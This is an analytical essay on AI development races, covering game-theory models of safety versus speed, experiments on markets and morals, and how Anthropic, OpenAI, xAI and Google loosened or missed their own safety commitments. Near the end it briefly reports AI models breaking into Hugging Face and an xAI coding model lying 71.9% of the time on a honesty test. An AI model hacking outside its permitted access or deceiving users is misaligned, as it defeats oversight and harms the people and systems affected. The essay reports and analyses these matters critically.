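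Bengio accepts much of Homann's diagnosis. At a 2026 event in Copenhagen, he said that even companies with well-meaning leaders face "a question of survival", and he concluded that democracies must make rules for all of them, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. But a researcher who resigns doesn't go bankrupt and usually has other offers, so by Ulrich's standard, others can expect more of her than of her employer. One possible employer is LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded that is trying to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio tells his readers that it needs people like them.

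Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, especially employees' access to information and resources. His advice to leave fits some employees better than others. If a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company may build its next model a little later, but if a safety researcher leaves, the company may build it just as soon and test it less well. Bengio answers that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to ask what her work has changed, but it does not show that leaving would change more.

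In reply to Coxon, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In his September essay, he defends building the technology anyway, arguing that a company that refuses to build AI deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He writes that he did not want to slow down earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

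Paddo complains that Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite remedy, since his plan does not halt training. The plan is also meant to give developers time without "sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. Ulrich would object that this treats commercial advantage as something a safety plan has to preserve, when the question is how much of it a company should be ready to give up. Homann would see nothing wrong with the wording, because no developer has to lose its competitive position if all of them slow down together.

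## Does competition really punish the careful developer?

The two-firm example is a prisoner's dilemma only because D, the points each firm loses in a disaster, is 100. If D is above 200, a firm no longer gains by rushing when its rival is careful, because the extra danger outweighs the better chance of winning. If D is above 300, it doesn't gain by rushing even when its rival rushes.

| Points each firm loses in a disaster | Both careful | One rushes alone | Both rush | What the firm does |
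| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 37.5 each | 30 for the firm that rushes, −30 for the careful one | −25 each | Copies its rival |
| 400 | 30 each | 0 for the firm that rushes, −60 for the careful one | −70 each | Is careful in either case |

Between 200 and 300, the firms are in an assurance game. Above 300, each firm does best to be careful whatever its rival does, so they don't need a rule or a promise.

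At a D of 250, a careful firm whose rival rushes ends up 5 points worse off than if it had rushed too. It should still be careful if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to be careful. At a D of 210 it would have to be 86% sure, but at 290 only 7%, so firms that barely trust each other may still hold back if they are frightened enough.

Homann's claim that competition punishes the scrupulous firm fits a D below 200, and Grace's analogy of a crowd on thin ice fits a D above 300. Homann and Grace disagree partly about how bad developers think a disaster would be, and for whom. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a board that thinks only of its shareholders may act on a low D even if it expects a catastrophe. A researcher at the same company who thinks AI might kill her children has a very high D.

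Rivals can also disagree about D. Suppose one firm puts it at 400 and the other at 100. The second firm rushes, while the first is careful and gets −60. Competition does punish the careful firm, since it will probably lose the race to the firm that worries less. But it has no reason to regret its choice, because it would have got −70 by rushing.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and infer that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. Hassabis's answer does not establish whether the firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's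 dilemma. A firm that knew its rivals would pause would pause too in an assurance game, but would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis was asked only what he would advocate, however, and a firm in either game would advocate a pause that included its rivals.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety. Cooperation is easier when developers trust one another, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose a lot if none does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by exploiting the others. Apart from trust, each condition is about one of the payoffs in the table, which a government or an industry body could try to change. For example, developers that shared the profits of a breakthrough would have less to gain by getting there first. A larger D mostly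 strengthens one of the five conditions, the shared loss when nobody cooperates.

### How much safety a race leaves

Real developers choose among many degrees of care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team in a race pick a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI:

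score = capability − s

The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By lowering its safety a little, a team raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also takes on extra risk, which matters to it only if it wins, as it does once in n races among n teams. The two effects balance when

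s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are safer when skill counts for more than haste, when they dislike each other less and when there are fewer of them. The following chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas, with μ set at 2, so that luck in capability can matter twice as much as the whole range of safety.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
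| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be careful if it is well ahead but has to cut corners if the second team is close behind. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close. The leading AI developers in 2026 are close, so greater competition is the more worrying effect.

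Enmity is the variable that companies can most easily change. Zarkesh's fear that Anthropic's staff have reasons to think badly of their rivals is about this variable, e. A developer that thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will accept a lot of risk to prevent that success, however sincerely it cares about safety. In the bottom two rows, where nobody is informed, five teams cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% by halving their enmity, without any rule.

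*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same industry resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal has become negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news page, that this happens because a catastrophe caused by others would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning applies in the two-firm example when D is 250, where each firm loses 25 points if both rush but would lose 30 if it alone were careful.

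The critical number also matters for policy. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but if there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. The model therefore offers a case for limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, and also for a cautious public developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, fewer teams are safer in most cases. A merger of two AI developers could raise prices while lowering the risk of catastrophe, but a competition authority is mandated to consider only the prices.

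These models all assume that safety slows a developer down or uses up resources it could have spent on speed, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. None of them includes customers who prefer the safer product or engineers who prefer the safer employer, so they cannot refute Amodei's race to the top, which depends on those preferences. They do show the competitive pressure that those preferences would have to overcome.

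### The price of falling a year behind

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows a rough estimate of the losses from a delay. In its example, three developers race through the period in which AI systems go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. At full speed, this takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper uses them only as an illustration. If they all survive, each developer keeps its business, and the winner also gets a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business.

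A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. By the same formula, a developer a year behind two level rivals wins it about 17% of the time. The developer that is behind keeps the rest of its business, so the lost year reduces its expected earnings by roughly a quarter. Homann would rightly call that a punishment, but it is far from the bankruptcy that Ulrich would accept as an excuse.

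Slowing down also causes a fairly short delay. A developer that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to research from 50% to 25% finishes after 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

Even so, the three developers hardly slow down. In the model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it takes at least 0.083 off the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger that equals 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a rule that bound all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the extra month. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Another 0.005 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.0025 is ordinary impatience. The best common rule would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

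The split partly reflects an assumption. The paper assumes that the developers race at full speed, then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that speed. It does show that impatience and shared danger alone could not explain a race that fast, so anyone who believes in such a race must also believe in a large prize for winning.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that if one developer credibly commits to holding back, the others should slow down too, because a rival that no longer fears being overtaken can spend more on safety. In the three-developer model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a developer's business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In the illustration, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a little restraint has no effect on rivals, though a lot of restraint makes them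 slow down somewhat.

The simpler two-firm example leads to the same answer. If one firm could make a binding promise to be careful, and the other believed it, the other would rush at a D of 100 and be careful at a D of 250. In an assurance game, one firm's credible promise is enough to make the other careful, but a policy that the firm can rewrite is not.

### When rivals can answer each other

So far each firm has made a single choice, but real developers watch each other for years. *Racing to Ruin* describes two firms that keep developing until they stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped, and the firms can keep selling what they have. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival takes time to notice,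 the firm that stopped loses ground while the rival keeps adding to the danger. When the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain.

Trust also matters in a version of the model where each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Low trust always ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and at high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Getting news faster about whether the other firm has stopped can even do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop.

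The second model by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is closer to what Amodei proposes. Firms can pause and start again, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster threatens only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If safety research moves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, there are two cutoffs for the level of risk:

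lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms race, and both are better off for it, because faster progress adds more to each firm's profits than the danger takes away. If the risk is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may race forever or may both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.

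This is a serious challenge to Homann. Whenever two firms would both be better off keeping pace with safety, they can do so without a government, because each knows that the other will start racing if it does. His tit for tat can therefore achieve much more than small first steps. But in the same model, the arrangement is easily spoiled. In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it loses only 1.5% of its expected profits compared with racing at once. A firm that maximizes profit will race to save even that 1.5%, although a firm with a conscience, or with managers who would rather not run the risk, could easily afford to lose it.

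The arrangement also depends on each firm seeing what its rival is doing. AI developers often have stronger models in the laboratory than on sale. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the intermediate range, when the maximum danger is low enough, cooperation survives a short delay in detection but collapses if the delay is longer. If the risk is high enough, cooperation survives any delay.

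Information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* and safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms can respond to it in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a rival that slows down and retaliate against one that doesn't. A developer deciding what to disclose might therefore want rivals to be able to check its pace, and might worry more about telling them exactly how close they are. But the same figures often reveal both, as OpenAI's published perplexity losses do.

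*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar, philosophical objection to the prisoner's dilemma. It rejects the claim that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point can reverse the example's result even with D at 100. Suppose a firm believes that if it is careful, its rival will be careful 80% of the time. It can then expect 36 points from being careful. If it also believes that rushing would make the rival rush more than 60% of the time, it can expect fewer than 36 from rushing. The usual analysis excludes such beliefs by assuming that the two firms choose at the same moment and only once. That assumption fits AI companies poorly, because they announce their models, hire each other's staff and read each other's safety reports.

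### When a rule would do harm

In the two-firm example, both firms always prefer mutual care because the prize is 100 points whether or not they take care. But the world may benefit from getting a useful technology sooner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this possibility in a model where firms imitate whichever competitors do best. An unsafe firm develops faster than a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

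Suppose the race is brief, the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, and unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast. If two firms both ignore safety, each gets its half of the prize 1.5 times as quickly, but keeps it only if there is no setback. Both do better than if both had been careful, as long as the chance of a setback is below 33%. But a lone unsafe firm takes the whole prize, so unsafe conduct spreads by imitation whenever the chance of a setback is below 78%.

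| Chance of a setback for an unsafe firm | What is best for the firms together | What imitation leads to | Effect of a safety rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Speed | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Unnecessary |

More competitors make the middle range larger and eliminate the range in which firms are careful without a rule. A large group is more likely to contain at least one reckless firm, and that firm wins. But when the race is long and firms earn most of their income from what they sell along the way, safe firms tend to prosper, and a regulator may even need to encourage risk.

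It seems strange to conclude that a regulator should stay away when there is a 30% chance of losing everything. The model leads to that conclusion because it counts only the racers' payoffs. Han and colleagues also checked a version in which the racers share the damage, and in short races the boundaries didn't move, but that version still leaves out the public. The result is sensible for a start-up gambling with its investors' money, but the range in which speed is best for everyone must be much smaller for a technology that could harm millions of bystanders.

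A regulator also has to know which range it is in, and with a new technology it usually doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this. Before each race, the two firms can agree to be safe. A firm that breaks the agreement is slowed down, either by its partner, which gives up some of its own speed to do so, or by an outside institution. A firm that refuses to sign can take risks without this penalty.

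A firm that refuses to sign gains nothing from its rival's good conduct, because the firms willing to sign are careful only toward others that sign and rush when they meet a refusal. In the paper's simulations of short races, such agreements led to good results in all three ranges, whereas punishing every unsafe firm did damage where speed was harmless. This supports Pies's view that firms can create part of the order they need, though only if someone enforces what they sign. But if one important developer refuses, all the others are released from their promises, and the public faces the full race.

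In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) model unenforced promises, such as the dozens of ethical codes that AI organizations have published. Each researcher in a group can spend part of her resources on following the code, and if too few do, everyone may lose. A researcher benefits from cooperating only when her own contribution is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds. For instance, if following the code takes 10% of her resources and she would lose half of them on average if the group failed, she should follow it when her contribution has more than a 20% chance of being decisive. That chance is higher in a small group. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that unenforced norms work best in small groups, when cooperation takes few resources and people think failure would be very harmful. AI developers meet two of these conditions fairly well, because there are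 few of them and they fear failure, but cooperation takes a lot of their resources.

### Mice, money and markets

Game theorists work out what self-interested players would do, while experiments can test whether competition makes ordinary people behave worse. The best-known experiment, *Morals and Markets* (2013) by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, gave German students the chance to earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory's needs, and the experimenters paid to keep alive those that the students spared. When students decided alone between 10 euros and the life of a mouse, 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs, where a seller had the mouse, a buyer had 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% were.

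Falk and Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, see others trading and tell themselves that somebody else will make the deal anyway. The last excuse was partly true in the larger market, where nine sellers could make at most seven deals, so two could refuse without lowering the number of deaths.

However, the sellers traded over several rounds, whereas the students who decided alone did so only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original pattern, then separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. People also became more willing to take the money when they faced the choice repeatedly without any market, and the researchers attributed the moral decline to repetition. That is hardly reassuring about AI companies, which face similar choices at every release. If repetition is the cause,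 managers may need to worry about their second and third compromises even when competition is weak.

Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), tested something closer to Amodei's theory. Firms in a laboratory market could make a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that did no harm, and buyers could tell them apart. In Switzerland, close to half of the products sold were harmless, and buyers paid extra for them. The share was much lower in China. In both countries, people behaved less responsibly in the market than when they made a similar choice outside it. So competition weakened restraint but didn't eliminate it, and how much remained depended a good deal on the participants.

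A responsible firm in this market had somewhat higher costs but could keep selling to the buyers who cared. A firm that wants to be first with a powerful AI may instead be competing for a single prize. Customers in the experiment also knew exactly what harm they were paying to avoid, whereas a business that buys access to an AI model can seldom judge how well the model's filter against biological weapons works. The experiment therefore probably overstates what customers would do for AI safety.

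### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play developers in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew when it would stop. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both players shared them if they tied.

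A player who made unsafe choices could lose everything he had earned to a setback, but only if he won or tied. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices he had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked gambling would be more careful than others. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose Unsafe even when it could lead to a 90% chance of losing everything.

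The game's rules help explain this result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same can expect 59 points. A player who instead plays Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with the 10% risk of a setback in the most dangerous group, that player can expect about 99 points. The game punishes perfect care harshly because a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. In real AI markets, companies that came second by a few weeks have so far fared better than the loser does in this game.

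The researchers found no effect where they expected one, so they looked at how each race had unfolded. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Because players responded to each other, the results fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma.

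The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes chance findings more likely. They also warn against reading the patterns as proof of cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

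An unsafe player in this game risked only his own winnings, whereas the moral question about AI developers is how they gamble with other people's lives. The mouse experiment involved harm to others but had no race. In both experiments, strangers played for small sums and never met again. The people who run AI companies have known each other for years, answer to boards and investors, and may go to prison or be remembered in history for what they decide. That could make them more careful than the volunteers or much less so. Above all, an experimenter chooses the participants' D and tells them what it is. Nobody knows what D the head of an AI company has in mind, and his public statements about it may be meant for regulators, recruits or shareholders.

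Some researchers now have AI models play such games, which is cheaper than paying people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models and first checked whether the models understood it. Some could recite the rules well but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Their choices also changed when the researchers relabeled the answers or supplied the arithmetic, although the game stayed the same. Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond to a rival in quite different ways. Simulated races between such models are therefore poor evidence about how people behave, and even poorer evidence about how companies do.

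## What AI companies did with their own commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy on when it would stop building. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. If its safeguards fell behind those requirements, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

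Homann would have predicted that the pledge would fail, but he expected competitors to exploit a scrupulous firm before it gave in. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never had to pause before it gave up its pledge.

### The pledge and its exceptions

The pledge always had an exception for reckless rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how that exception grew into the main part of the policy.

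| Version | What Anthropic does if its safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pauses | It may loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pauses | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
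| 3.0, February 2026 | Reports the risk and explains why it is going ahead | It delays only if it has a clear lead, or if every comparable rival has strong safeguards |

All three versions make Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals', as Homann's tit for tat does. But a firm that plays tit for tat starts by cooperating. Anthropic did so under the old policy, starting with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others had none. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others have them or if it is well ahead. If every developer had such a policy, they could all wait for each other forever, even in an assurance game where each would rather be careful.

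Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons, but it gave up promises about more capable models. For example, it had promised security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and now recommends this to the whole industry instead. It also dropped the earlier of its two thresholds for automated research, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The remaining threshold is a model that could make two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

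Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He added that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essay and led the work on the new policy, accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. But he says changing the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed a year. Three more versions took effect by the end of May, so smaller changes evidently take less time.

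### Competition or a badly designed promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to competition it expected. However, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

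Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives more weight to flaws in the old policy. If staff had judged that a model had crossed the next danger line, the company would have had to pause, which could have done it great damage. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The old policy also called for protecting models past that line from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the line within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

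These two explanations have more in common than Karnofsky suggests. A pause would have been so damaging mainly because rivals would have kept going. If a rule had stopped every developer at the same point, Anthropic's staff could have reported a dangerous model with much less fear for the company. Competition can therefore distort a company's judgment of the danger as well as its response to it. The two-firm example leaves this out because it assumes both firms know the chance of disaster.

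Karnofsky also disagrees with the new policy's diagnosis. He does not see the race as a coordination problem, and he denies that it resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a pause as an opportunity. His point makes more sense if he means that these companies would refuse to slow down even if everyone else did. In that case, Buchanan's unanimous agreement is impossible, and someone would have to impose a rule on the companies that refuse. Karnofsky does not name them. Five months later, senior people at several leading developers signed the July letter, which is some evidence that fewer companies are unwilling than he thought.

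Karnofsky's other objection is that a pause might not alarm anybody. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were of little use to someone making a biological weapon. More than nine months later, even after a large randomized trial, it still could not show that the danger was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and he thinks a company that stopped during it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Amodei expects responsible conduct to attract recruits, but his examples are practices that let researchers keep working at the frontier, so the two men may not disagree.

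The old policy did change what Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons without a policy very much like it. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Anthropic kept the policy when it required filters that used a few percent of revenue-earning computing, but abandoned it when it seemed it might require years of delay.

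Karnofsky has a financial interest here. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that he, through his wife, and Amodei both stand to gain a fortune from Anthropic's share sale. Williams and Freund have no such stake. They were unhappy with the change at first, but they already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they came to prefer the change to leaving in place a promise the company would not have honored. They also think that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was. Homann would not excuse Anthropic from the duty to push for regulation.

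### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes three promises about competitors. If it has a model that could greatly speed up research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could put in place with no more effort or cost than the rival, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

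The promise to match careful rivals makes sense in an assurance game, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that Anthropic cannot check. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm, because companies know little about each other's precautions. The promise to delay when ahead does not depend on others' good behavior, but it is unlikely to apply while the leading developers are as close as they were in 2026.

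The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival.

That last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose all developers but one have this clause, and the exception releases a model with weak safeguards. The others may lower their standards almost to its level, but they cannot then drag one another further down, because each must keep better safeguards than the company it is reacting to. Standards fall again only if the careless company lowers its own. Briefs would recognize this as a limited form of marginal morality. But OpenAI decides for itself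 whether it has met the conditions, and the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their standards.

Google DeepMind wrote in its framework in 2025 that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability counts for less if another developer's model already has it. Several companies had therefore reserved the right to react to their rivals well before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

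### Breaking rules that cost little

Companies have also failed to follow commitments that would have been easy to keep. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025, xAI published the framework it had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, six months late. The framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

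In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google first referred to its evaluation of the older model, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with documentation. Gallagher infers that users had probably had the new model all along. Also in February, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated high-risk for hacking. It conceded in its safety report that its precautions might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two outside experts who read the wording found it clear.

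These lapses more likely happened because nobody outside the companies could make them comply than because of competition alone. When there is no penalty for breaking a rule, a small advantage or mere haste is enough for a company to break it. Google would hardly have lost the race by publishing an evaluation a week earlier, and xAI could have written a narrower rule in the first place.

The Midas Project looks for failures, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025 for the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House since 2023. They scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting their models from theft, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some may have had good protection but kept it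 secret, because publishing the details could help thieves. Even so, competition cannot easily explain such a wide range of scores among companies in the same industry.

The study by Stelling and colleagues, in which the median score was 18%, graded what companies had written in the frameworks that grew out of the Seoul summit. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also covers what companies do. A panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D in planning for the most extreme risks. The grades rest partly on the judges' opinions about what a good company would do, so they are less exact than they look. But the companies at the front, which had the most to lose from slowing down, scored higher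 than those trying to catch up.

### A refusal and a replacement

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War. Anthropic was replaced, as the chemist George in Bernard Williams's thought experiment worried he would be if he refused a job.

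OpenAI replaced Anthropic, but Altman said that his company's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that it ruled out much, because it allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to set the limits. Because the work is classified, outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's limits hold, and so whether Anthropic's refusal kept the military from getting everything it had asked for or only changed the supplier.

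Competition explains why OpenAI stepped in so quickly, but not why the government punished Anthropic so severely. A company that turns down a customer normally loses only that customer, but this one was a government that could drive away others as well. Order ethicists look to the state for rules that protect scrupulous firms, yet in this case the state penalized scruples more heavily than the market would have.

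Anthropic nevertheless kept to this refusal and gave up the pledge to pause. This may be partly because it could survive losing the government's business but believed it would lose its place at the frontier if it paused for long. The refusal also concerned two uses that are easy to understand, while no one could say exactly when a model had crossed the next danger threshold, which gave the company far more room to persuade itself that a model had not crossed it.

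### OpenAI stops training

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's, a belief OpenAI tested within six months. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested much the same as Karnofsky, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

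After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development that OpenAI says took no part in the break-in. It slowed work on Astra until it had better safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

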